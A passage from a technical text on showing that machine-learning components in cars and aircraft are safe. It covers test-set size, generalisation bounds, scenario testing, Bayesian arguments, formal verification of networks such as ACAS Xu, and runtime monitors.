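Injuries are common enough to measure within a few million miles. But injury rates are an imperfect substitute for death rates, because an automated car could have fewer minor collisions than people do and still fail badly in rare situations at high speed. Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015, with 11 crashes, two of which caused injuries. That was too little driving to compare its injury or death rate with that of human drivers. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that accurate measurement may be impossible until a great many automated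 cars are on the road.

Strigini later defended the reasoning but stressed its conditions. In a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, he wrote that the conclusion holds if distance without an accident is the *only* evidence and neither the car nor the way people use it changes. Developers nearly always have other evidence, and much of it comes from test sets.

### How many images a test set needs

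Most detectors make some mistakes, so developers need to know how far the error rate on the test set could be from the true one. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits the chance of a large difference. For n independent images and a margin ε:

P(|measured error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²)

For a margin of 1 percentage point and 99.9 per cent confidence, ε is 0.01 and the right-hand side must be 0.001. Solving for n gives:

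n = ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 38,000

If a detector is wrong on 1 per cent of 38,000 independent images, its developers can claim a true error rate below 2 per cent, a margin of 1 percentage point. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take 3.8 million images, because the number of images needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any true error rate, so the limit it gives is looser than necessary when errors are rare. If the detector made no mistakes on the same 38,000 images, the 99.9 per cent version of the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.018 per cent on its error rate.

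The formula doesn't include the size of the network, so a network with a billion weights needs no more test images than one with a thousand, as long as the developers froze it before they saw the results. If they test 100 candidates and keep the best, the inequality has to hold for all 100 at once, and the requirement rises to about 61,000 images, which is still practical. Reusing the test images is a bigger problem. If developers study the failures, change the network and test again on the same images, each new network depends on the test set and the formula no longer applies.

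### Why video frames count for less

A camera that takes 30 frames a second records about 38,000 frames in 21 minutes. Despite the number of frames, 21 minutes of driving isn't strong evidence, because consecutive frames aren't independent. They show the same pedestrian in the same coat and the same light, so if the detector misses her in one frame, it will probably miss her in the next.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem, since people in the same household also tend to give similar answers. For sequences of m frames each:

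effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between errors in two frames of the same sequence. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the detector is either right on every frame of a sequence or wrong on every frame. With 380 sequences of 100 frames and ρ = 0.5, the 38,000 frames give about as much information as 750 independent images, and the margin of error grows from 1 percentage point to roughly 7.

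Durand and colleagues tested their camera-based runway detector for landing on 3,488 real images, but the images come from only nine flights. The margin of error depends on how independent the images are. If they were all independent, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of 3.3 percentage points at 99.9 per cent confidence. If each flight counted as one observation, the margin would be 65 points, and the test would show almost nothing. The true margin is somewhere between the two, and Durand and colleagues publish no estimate of the correlation between images from the same flight.

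The developers kept images of the same landing from appearing in both the training and test sets. This prevents the network from scoring well by memorizing a landing, but it doesn't make the test images independent of one another. They also trained on runways at all 65 airports that the company's cargo airline served, which they call "healthy overfitting". This is sensible for an airline with fixed routes, but the test score then measures performance only on new flights to familiar runways, so it would be poor evidence for an operator that flies elsewhere.

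### Bounds without a test set

Real test images are expensive, so researchers have also looked for limits on the error that developers could calculate from the training data. These generalisation bounds are what EASA's objective LM-04 asks for. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) gives their general form:

generalisation gap ≤ √[(complexity + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training examples and δ is the chance that the bound fails. "Complexity" measures how many different functions the model could have learned. A classic measure is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that the model family can fit under every possible labelling. For neural networks, it grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of layers.

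For a network with 10 million weights and 100,000 training images, using the number of weights alone as the complexity gives a bound of √(10⁷ / 10⁵) = 10, or 1,000 per cent. An error rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so the bound is true but tells us nothing about the network. Researchers call such a bound vacuous. Lowering it to 1 per cent would take about 100 billion training images.

The bound is loose because it has to cover the worst function the network could have learned. EASA's publication describes an experiment in which researchers gave the images in two standard data sets random labels, and the networks memorised them almost as easily as the true ones. A network trained on random labels can only guess on new images. The same architecture trained on true labels may recognise new images very well, but a bound that depends only on the architecture is the same for both networks.

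Newer bounds take account of the data and the trained model. PAC-Bayesian bounds, for example, measure how far training moved the model from the developers' initial assumptions. Compression bounds use a smaller network that behaves almost identically to the original. Results are uneven. A study of more than 10,000 trained networks compared over 40 complexity measures and found that some were surprisingly bad at predicting which networks would generalise.

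### What two European projects found

EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean studied these bounds in two joint projects. The first, which ended in 2020, used a landing system as its example and introduced the W-shaped process. According to a later EASA publication, the 2020 report found that theoretical bounds could be much larger than the errors seen in practice and recommended measuring errors on separate validation and test data.

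The second project used a system that detects other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) attaches much the same conditions to a performance guarantee as EASA's concept paper does. These conditions concern the inputs in flight, the reuse of the test set and the move to the aircraft's computer.

EASA then commissioned MLEAP, a two-year project by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. EASA had planned to use the results to help complete the methods in its concept paper. The team tried methods on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and imitating the tables of a collision-avoidance system for drones.

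*MLEAP*, by Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, reports that bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. This is awkward for certification, because the compact network that imitates a table is already the easiest case to check. Developers most need bounds for image networks, but don't get useful ones.

The results on data were also inconclusive. The team identified more than 15 factors that influence completeness and representativeness, but no method it tested could isolate even a few of them. Its experiments on speech data produced nothing helpful. The full publication describes the field as immature and notes that completeness and representativeness can conflict. If developers add many pictures of snow to make the data complete, snow becomes more common in the data than in operation, and they have to reweight the overall error rate.

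One of the major difficulties was finding out how often each condition occurs in operation. Hoeffding's inequality takes that knowledge for granted.

### Assumptions behind the numbers

A confidence level of 99.9 per cent accounts only for bad luck in drawing the sample, not for the chance that developers sampled from the wrong conditions. Suppose a sign detector meets snow on 2 per cent of its approaches to a holding position and misses half the signs there, but the test set contains no snow. The true miss rate is then about one percentage point higher than the test suggests. Adding a million more images without snow would narrow the calculated margin but would not correct this error. EASA's publication notes that real applications often violate the assumption that training and test conditions are identical, because the conditions for collecting data change.

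The labels must also be correct. If annotators mislabel 1 per cent of the images, a detector with a measured error of 1 per cent could have a true error anywhere from zero to 2 per cent. A team that wants to demonstrate a miss rate of 0.1 per cent therefore needs labels with an error rate well below that. Random labelling errors may partly cancel out, but errors that the annotator and the network share are worse. If both miss a person in dark clothes, the test counts the network's miss as a correct result.

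Finally, the model has to stay the same. Strictly, every retraining resets the count of failure-free miles to zero, so a company that updates its cars every few weeks would never reach 275 million. Vin and colleagues reduce this problem by verifying components separately, so developers repeat the work only for components that changed, but they still have to retest a retrained network.

Even when all these assumptions hold, the result is an average. Belkacem and colleagues remind developers who reach 95 per cent accuracy to ask how the other 5 per cent of cases are distributed. The same number of errors may be tolerable if spread thinly over all conditions but could be fatal if concentrated in one kind of approach.

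### Testing scenarios instead of miles

Most miles are uneventful and reveal little about rare dangers. In scenario-based testing, engineers stage the dangerous situations and estimate separately how often they occur. Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars once in 100,000 miles, and the car is allowed to fail to stop in at most one such case in 1,000. The resulting accident rate is at most 1 in 100 million miles. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate on the road would take 300 million miles without such an accident, compared with only 3,000 staged tests without a failure.

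The saving depends on a good estimate of how often children run out, and on tests in which the child's size, speed and clothing vary as they do in the real world. The calculation also leaves out any scenario nobody has listed, which is the unknown and hazardous area of ISO 21448.

Running three thousand tests with a moving dummy is still slow, so developers run most scenarios in simulation. Durand and colleagues used Bayesian safety validation to test a runway detector with very few scenarios. A program tests the detector at some combinations of distance and glide angle, fits a model of where the detector fails, and then chooses the next combinations near the suspected boundary of the failure region. Weighting that region by how often each combination occurs gives an overall failure probability. After 33 steps, the estimate was 5.8 × 10⁻³, far above the target of 10⁻⁴.

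They had stopped the search early on purpose, to illustrate what a developer might do after a bad result. They suggested, for example, activating the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it would meet the target. This is reasonable, but the developer would be choosing the limit by looking at the failures, so the new claim would need fresh tests. The estimate also depends on the fitted model's assumption that failures form regions with fairly smooth edges, because thirty-three observations can't directly demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁴.

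Computing power is a smaller obstacle than it was in 1993. Running 100,000 simulations in parallel at ten times real speed would cover 3 billion hours in about four months. This would give a very precise failure rate, but only for the simulated world.

Direct comparisons between simulation and the real world are scarce. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports one. The researchers simulated an automated car meeting pedestrians, then repeated selected cases with a real car on a test track. About 62 per cent of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and about 93 per cent of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track.

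These percentages come from one car, one simulator and a small number of selected cases, so they aren't rates for ordinary driving. They suggest that simulation is better at finding failures than at ruling them out. If a simulated failure turns out to be false, the team loses an afternoon of track testing. But if 7 per cent of simulated passes are wrong, a simulated failure rate of one in a million is no evidence that the real rate is close to that. Durand and colleagues recommend flying the test points that their method selects, which would check the simulator where an error matters most.

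### Adding what the assessor already believes

The calculations so far leave out evidence of careful design and successful tests of a similar car. Bayesian inference can include it. An assessor starts with a prior, which states how likely each possible failure rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. But few people could justify a complete prior. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) therefore developed a more cautious method, conservative Bayesian inference, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. The assessor states only one or two beliefs, and the calculation uses the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable answer.

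Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that a driverless car's fatality rate is at most a tenth of the human rate, and wants to be 95 per cent confident that it is no worse than the human rate. Call the lower rate ε and the human rate p. In the least favourable case, the 90 per cent sits exactly at ε. The other 10 per cent sits just above p, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to catch by driving. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the car meets the human rate is:

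0.9 × e^(−nε) / (0.9 × e^(−nε) + 0.1 × e^(−np))

This reaches 95 per cent when n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε), which is about 76 million miles. The prior belief therefore reduces the required distance by almost three quarters from 275 million miles.

The next table repeats the calculation for other priors.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most a tenth of the human rate | Miles without a death for 95% confidence in the human rate |
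|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | none |

Critics object to this sensitivity. An assessor who raises the stated belief from 90 to 95 per cent needs 76 million fewer miles of driving, without having learned anything new about the car. The method uses conservative assumptions for everything the assessor leaves unspecified, but it uses the stated belief without checking it. Defenders can answer that assessors make such judgements anyway, and that writing down the number lets others challenge it. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't give assessors a way to find the right number.

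Prior confidence is most valuable when it is confidence that a system has no dangerous flaws at all. If the chance of such a flaw is a small number x, then after n failure-free hours the expected failure rate is at most about 0.37 × x/n. Rushby's rough estimate for conventional flight software puts x at 10⁻⁴, so 37,000 failure-free hours would bring the expected rate down to 10⁻⁹ per hour. With testing alone, it would take 3 billion hours to reach 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than that, although a confidence limit is a stronger claim than an expected rate.

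Developers of a sign detector can't use this shortcut, because they already know the detector misses some signs. They would need a prior about how often it fails. To justify 90 per cent confidence, an assessor would want a record of similar networks, built by similar methods, about nine in ten of which proved that good in service. There are decades of such experience with conventional avionics, but very little so far with ML components.

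## What formal proof can establish about a network

A test shows what a network does with the inputs somebody tried. Formal verification uses mathematics to show what it does with every input in a stated region, including inputs nobody has tried. The claim has this form:

for every input x in the region X, the output N(x) has the property P

A verification tool searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lacks the property. If the tool shows none exists, it has proved the claim. If it finds one, the developers have a concrete failure to study.

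### A proof about two neurons

The contrast network from the section on code coverage is small enough to verify by hand. For neighbouring pixels with brightness x₁ and x₂:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the contrast y should never exceed 1. The quickest way to check this is with interval bounds, which track the range of possible values through the network layer by layer. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it includes the case where both neurons reach 1 at once. That case is impossible, since a pixel can't be both brighter and darker than its neighbour.

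Case splitting removes this slack. Once a tool has fixed whether each ReLU neuron is on or off, only simple linear arithmetic remains:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
- If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ = 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1.

The two cases cover every input, so the claim holds for all of them. A tool can also split the input region. If it halves each pixel's range, interval bounds are enough to prove the claim in each of the four resulting squares.

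The method also finds the wrong weights that neuron coverage missed, h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − 4x₂). A tool that tries to prove y ≤ 1 soon finds a counterexample at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where y is 2. But a proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down, and a broken network that always outputs 0 would also satisfy y ≤ 1.

### Completeness against size

A network with n ReLU neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons, which for 300 neurons is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every such problem.

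A complete tool always returns a proof or a counterexample, given enough time. An incomplete tool, such as one that calculates only interval bounds, is fast but sometimes returns "unknown". Most leading tools combine the two approaches by calculating bounds tighter than simple intervals and splitting the problem into smaller cases only where those bounds are inconclusive.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools on hardware of equal cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. The table gives its results on five groups of problems.

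| Networks | Size | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 parameters each | Suitable advisories in stated encounters | 139 proved, 47 violated, of 186 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | Correct class when selected pixels change within limits | 18 proved, of 18 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | Correct class when every pixel changes by up to 1/255 | 123 proved, of 200 |
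| Simplified YOLO detector | Images of 52 × 52 pixels | At least one box still finds the object | 66 proved, of 72 |
| Three traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | Correct sign when every pixel changes within limits | 0 proved, 36 violated, of 45 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Across a tiny region around one image, most ReLU neurons stay either on or off, so the tool has few neurons to split into cases, even in a very large network. The transformers are small but contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

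### Why collision avoidance moved from tables to networks

Large airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The ACAS X family is its intended replacement, and ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns. Its designers did not write the rules by hand. They described encounters as a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states, the actions available, the probability of each next state, and a reward for each action. Near collisions carry a large penalty, and unnecessary alerts a small one. A program then calculates a score Q for each action a in each state s:

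Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

R is the immediate reward, T is the probability of moving to state s′, and γ slightly discounts future rewards. The score is the immediate reward plus the discounted average score of the best next action. The program repeats the calculation until the scores settle, and the aircraft takes the action with the best score.

According to Christensen and colleagues, the raw output of this calculation takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Even when shrunk by a factor of about 180, the ACAS Xu table takes more than 2 GB, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce the scores in less than 3 MB. The system picks a network based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and chooses between a weak or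 strong left turn, a weak or strong right turn, and "clear of conflict", which means no action is needed.

### What Reluplex proved in 2017

Katz and his co-authors checked ten properties on this early prototype. Their tool, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It allows neurons' values to violate the ReLU rule temporarily, repairs them one neuron at a time, and splits a neuron into two cases only after five repairs. After it had split about a tenth of the neurons, the bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

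Reluplex proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead. For another property, it succeeded on 41 networks and timed out on four, after about four and a half days of computing. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems in the competition's version of this benchmark, within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

One counterexample revealed a problem with the requirement. The researchers had expected that "clear of conflict" would never get the worst score when the intruder was distant and slow, but Reluplex found violations in 35 networks. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

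### Whether the aircraft stay apart

Each of these properties concerns a single advisory, but a collision depends on a whole series of advisories and on how the aircraft respond. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call such properties "sanity checks". They analysed the closed loop instead, meaning the network together with the movement of the aircraft:

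1. Divide the possible encounters into small cells.
2. Use a verification tool to find every advisory the network could give in each cell.
3. Calculate every cell the aircraft could reach one second later, within limits on acceleration or turn rate.
4. Repeat this, and check whether any path leads to a near mid-air collision.

Where a step can't be exact, the analysis includes extra possibilities so that it never misses a real one. If no path it considers leads to a collision, the real aircraft can't collide as long as they stay within the assumed limits. Julian and Kochenderfer proved this for VerticalCAS, which advises climbs and descents, and HorizontalCAS, which advises turns. Both are open-source systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X. The proofs rely on narrow assumptions. The HorizontalCAS analysis assumes that both aircraft fly at constant speeds, and the VerticalCAS analysis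 covers only intruders in level flight. When the researchers relaxed the limits on movement far enough, they could no longer guarantee safety.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the 45 networks that Reluplex had checked. They started from collisions and worked backwards, one second at a time, to see whether any normal encounter could lead to one. They found collisions even under assumptions that favoured the system, namely perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight. The networks had passed most of the 2017 checks, so a system can have every property on a sensible list proved and still let two aircraft collide. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, Bak and Tran could prove that a version that rounds its inputs is safe.

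Other researchers have developed different kinds of guarantee. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) gives a guarantee for vertical collision avoidance over unlimited time, whereas most closed-loop tools cover only a fixed period. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) calculates probabilistic guarantees from a stochastic model of aircraft motion. Both kinds of guarantee depend on how well the models describe real flight.

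### Safety Nets

A Safety Net, which combines a network with stored corrections, guarantees agreement with the original table, but the proof does not cover how the aircraft moves. In flight, the system uses the stored advisory for the current input if there is one, and otherwise uses the network's output.

Damour and colleagues built the first version in 2021 for a slice of ACAS Xu, with fixed speeds and both aircraft at the same altitude. They divided this slice into 304,000 boxes and used verification tools to check whether the network agreed with the table throughout each box. Where the tools couldn't prove agreement, they stored the table's entries for that box. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues published Safety Nets for the open-source systems HCAS and VCAS. They checked every point on the tables' grids. The table below uses their figures for all three designs.

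| | 2021 design | HCAS, 2026 | VCAS, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units checked | 304,000 boxes | 2.2 million grid points | 36.5 million grid points |
| Network agrees with the table | 95.4% to 95.8% | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 122 to 218 MB | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 39 to 162 kB | 1.5 MiB | 221 MiB |

Christensen and his co-authors compared 120 network designs, which differed in depth, width, type of neuron and training target, and trained each design five times for every network in the system. Three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 neurons worked best. Plain ReLU neurons did better than two newer types. Training the network only to pick the best advisory, rather than to reproduce the scores of all the others as well, also helped. A better network reduces the size of the system but doesn't make it safer, because the stored entries correct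 every error on the grid.

The study reports that the combined system is almost three orders of magnitude smaller than a table for HCAS and slightly more than one order of magnitude smaller for VCAS. But the table in that comparison is the 4 GiB one that a full ACAS X would need, and HCAS and VCAS are much simpler. A plain list that stores the advisory for each grid point in one byte would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, and each list is smaller than the Safety Net that replaces it. More compact storage could shrink the VCAS Safety Net to an estimated 20 MiB. Compression matters much more for the full ACAS Xu, which would have over a billion grid points for each network, but the study doesn't test it at that scale.

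The guarantee is still strong. Because the table is a complete specification, developers can check every grid point and don't have to estimate how well the network generalises, which EASA's objective LM-04 otherwise requires. The table needs its own safety argument, because the Safety Net will reproduce any bad advisory in it.

### Agreement at points and agreement over regions

Suppose the table's entries for distances of 1,000 and 2,000 feet are both "strong left". A network could output "strong left" at both distances and "clear of conflict" at 1,500 feet. Checking only the grid points would miss this error, but the 2021 method would reveal it because it requires agreement over the whole box between the points.

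The 2026 design avoids the problem by rounding each measured state to the nearest grid point before using the stored entries or the network, so the network never receives 1,500 feet as an input. But rounding also changes the system's behaviour. The original tables interpolate, blending the scores of neighbouring entries. If the entry at 1,000 feet is "strong left" and the one at 2,000 feet is "clear of conflict", the blended scores might favour the turn up to 1,700 feet, while the rounded system stops advising it at 1,500. Christensen and his co-authors leave proofs over whole intervals to future work. Bak and Tran's backward analysis uses similar rounding, so researchers could perhaps adapt it to check whether the rounded system keeps aircraft apart.

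### Pixels have no table

A table for a pedestrian detector would be impossibly large. A colour image of only 52 × 52 pixels has 8,112 values. With 256 levels each, the number of possible images has more than 19,000 digits. Even a computer that could list them all would have no rule for deciding which show a pedestrian. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point out that safety requirements refer to objects, their positions and movement, rather than pixels.

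Some networks fall between these extremes. Collins Aerospace supplied the competition with networks that predict the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. Engineers can't write down the right prediction for every reading, but they can require that the prediction moves in the right direction when the readings change, or stays within a stated range. Several tools settled all 62 of these problems, proving that the requirement held in 45 and finding counterexamples in 17.

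For images, researchers usually prove local robustness. They take one image that the network classifies correctly and prove that no pixel changes within a small limit, whether from an attack or sensor noise, can change the class. With a limit of 1/255, each pixel value can move by up to one brightness level. Each image needs its own proof, so a team that has no picture of a person with an umbrella will have no proof that covers that case.

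The permitted changes also differ from those that occur on a road. Durand and colleagues note that pixel noise can represent realistic sensor errors but does not capture changes in brightness, colour saturation or scale. If a cloud darkens every pixel by 20 levels, the image falls far outside a limit of one level. In 2023 they also considered formal tools too slow and too restricted for real aerospace vision models. The competition's results on larger networks have weakened that objection, but the one about pixel noise still holds.

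One group of problems in the competition does describe a physical change, the movement of an indoor robot's camera. Three tools settled 99 of the 100 cases. But the movements are around a hundredth of a millimetre, or a tiny fraction of a degree. At 50 km/h, a car moves about 46 centimetres between frames of a camera that takes 30 a second, about 46,000 times as far as the robot's camera moves in these problems.

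Wider limits reduce both a classifier's accuracy and the share of images on which it can be proved robust. Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, supplied classifiers for small photographs that he had trained to make proofs easier. One, trained for a limit of 2/255, classified 83.5 per cent of test images correctly and was provably robust on 66 per cent. Another, trained for a limit of 8/255, classified only 57 per cent correctly and was provably robust on 35 per cent. Training a pedestrian detector this way would allow a developer to prove robustness in more cases, but the detector would miss more pedestrians.

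Researchers can also connect the network to a second network that generates images. In one problem, the generator receives a distance and four numbers that vary the scene, and draws a car at that distance. The tool checks whether the network under test estimates the distance correctly. Engineers can therefore specify the claim using five numbers instead of pixels. The best tools proved the required property in eight of 21 problems and found violations in twelve. The proofs cover only scenes that the generator can draw, so developers still need tests to show that real camera images resemble them.

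### Rounding errors and wrong answers

Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds first and 1 if it subtracts first. A network performs thousands or millions of additions, and different processors may carry them out in a different order. A property proved for exact arithmetic can therefore fail on the aircraft's computer when an output lies very close to the limit.

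Rounding can also affect the verification tool. Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed. Katz and his co-authors measured the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result. In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as right. In 2026 the organisers required inputs to satisfy the limits exactly and recalculated the outputs with one fixed program. But Ladner and his co-authors say that borderline cases can still depend on numerical details.

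Developers can allow for rounding error by adding a margin to the property they prove. If a detection counts at a score above 0.500, they can try to prove that the score stays above 0.510 and show separately that rounding never shifts it by as much as 0.010. Some tools, such as PyRAT, can include rounding in their bounds. Storing the weights with fewer digits for the aircraft's computer creates a different network, which needs a new proof.

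Verification tools also contain ordinary bugs. In the competition's main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and another tool gave 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

A wrong proof is harder to detect than a wrong counterexample, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool that finished tenth overall reported proofs for all 200 cases, while the overall winner reported 123. The tenth-placed tool's proofs may be right, but the benchmark's designers had removed the cases for which they could find counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "proved" would also have received full marks. The organisers hope eventually to require tools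 to output each proof in a form that a separate program can check.

### What DO-333 lets a proof replace

Under DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, developers can use proof in place of many reviews and analyses and some requirements-based tests. The method must be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false, and developers must justify every assumption. They must still run some tests on the real hardware, because a proof relies on a description of the computer that could be wrong.

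If developers verify low-level requirements entirely by proof, they have no tests whose structural coverage they could measure. DO-333 asks them to show four other things:

- the proofs cover each requirement completely;
- the set of requirements is complete, so that it specifies an output for every input condition;
- the software has no unintended flow of data between its inputs and outputs;
- it contains no extraneous code.

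The committee wrote these conditions for conventional code, but they also suit a collision-avoidance network well. The network's table specifies an advisory for every grid point, so a complete check also rules out unintended behaviour at those points, which code coverage can't do for a network. A developer who proved local robustness for a million street images would still not meet the second condition, because the requirements would not cover images outside the small regions around those million.

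## Runtime monitors as a safety mechanism

A runtime monitor is a separate part that watches an ML component during operation and triggers a safe response when something looks wrong. It works on the inputs that arrive in use, while tests and proofs before release cover only inputs that somebody tried or described. If the monitor is simple enough, developers can verify it with the conventional methods that don't work on the neural network. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls runtime monitoring the most likely near-term path to certifying advanced controllers, at least until engineers can prove more about neural networks directly.

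### A complex controller with a simple backup

Engineers call the basic design Simplex. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed it in the 1990s so that operators could try out new control software on a running system. An aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway would need four parts:

- an unverified component, here a network that estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline;
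- a monitor that checks whether the aircraft is still safely on the taxiway;
- a simpler, verified fallback, here a command to brake;
- a switch that passes control from the network to the fallback when the monitor raises an alarm.

The monitor has to raise the alarm while the fallback can still prevent the accident. If the aircraft is drifting sideways at 0.5 metres per second and needs 4 seconds to stop, it will drift another 2 metres after the alarm. If the monitor's position estimate can also be wrong by 1 metre, the alarm threshold has to be at least 3 metres from the edge.

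The standards body ASTM International adopted this design for unmanned aircraft in F3269, first published in 2017 and revised in 2021. The standard covers any "complex function" that is too hard to verify, whether or not it uses ML. According to Cofer (2020) in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, it is meant to let manufacturers keep improving the complex function without recertifying the aircraft, because the monitors would still limit what the function can do. Zheng and colleagues propose a Simplex layer for systems that contain much larger, general-purpose AI models.

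Military aircraft already use a system of this kind without any ML. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over when a fighter is about to fly into the ground, so the human pilot takes the place of the complex function being monitored. It acts only after a pilot would normally have pulled up, which keeps unwanted interventions rare. It can act this late because the recovery, rolling upright and climbing, is quick and predictable.

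### What each kind of monitor can detect

**Checks on the operational design domain (ODD)** compare current conditions with the declared ones. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built one for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The monitor checks whether the aircraft is inside an approach cone, for example no more than 3 nautical miles from the runway and banked by no more than 10 degrees. In service, satellite navigation and inertial sensors would supply these values. These few comparisons are easy to verify as ordinary software, but they miss every error the network makes inside the cone. They also miss any condition that isn't measured. For example, the ODD required clear daylight, but the images came without weather data, so the monitor could not check for fog.

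*Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) describes a tool under development at the German Aerospace Center that would derive both the test scenarios and the monitor from one formal model of the ODD. This would keep the two consistent, but any condition left out of the model would be missing from both.

**Output checks** compare the network's output with physical limits or with data from a second sensor. A runway 45 metres wide spans about 1.3 degrees from 2 kilometres away, so a bounding box twice that wide must be wrong. A runway also can't jump sideways between two frames. These rules miss plausible errors, such as a box around a parallel runway of the same width. Satellite navigation could reveal that mistake if it is accurate enough to tell the two runways apart.

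Missed objects are harder for a runtime monitor to catch in a car than in an aircraft. During an approach, there must be a runway ahead, so the monitor can treat an image with no runway detected as a warning. For a pedestrian detector, detecting nobody is normal. The monitor can't distinguish an empty street from a missed person by checking the detector's output alone, so it needs another way to detect people.

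**Uncertainty estimates** indicate how far to trust an individual answer. The simplest is the network's own confidence score. Developers can also run several networks and measure how much they disagree. Both methods miss errors made with high confidence, including those that all the networks share.

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a safety margin. Suppose developers have 999 calibration images and measure how far the network's box would have to expand in each one to contain the whole runway. They sort the 999 distances and enlarge every future box by the 990th smallest. The enlarged box will contain the runway at least 99 per cent of the time if future images come from the same distribution as the calibration images. The 99 per cent is an average over all images, so all the failures could still occur in haze.

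**Out-of-distribution detectors** look for inputs unlike the training data. Dario and colleagues measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, pixel variation and number of edges. Their monitor rejected an image if any of these was extreme compared with the training images. Other detectors compare patterns inside the network or, like SMIRK's safety cage, try to reconstruct the image. They can flag snow or a faulty camera even if nobody listed these in advance. But they can also miss failures on ordinary-looking images and reject unusual images that the network would have handled correctly.

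### How much a monitor reduces the failure rate

If the fallback always works, the remaining danger comes from failures that the monitor misses:

dangerous failure rate = component's failure rate × P(monitor misses | component has failed)

The condition after the vertical bar matters a great deal. Suppose the taxiing network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours. Engineers test the monitor by adding artificial errors to the network's output, and the monitor misses 1 in 100 of these. If it misses real errors at the same rate, the dangerous failure rate is 10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per hour.

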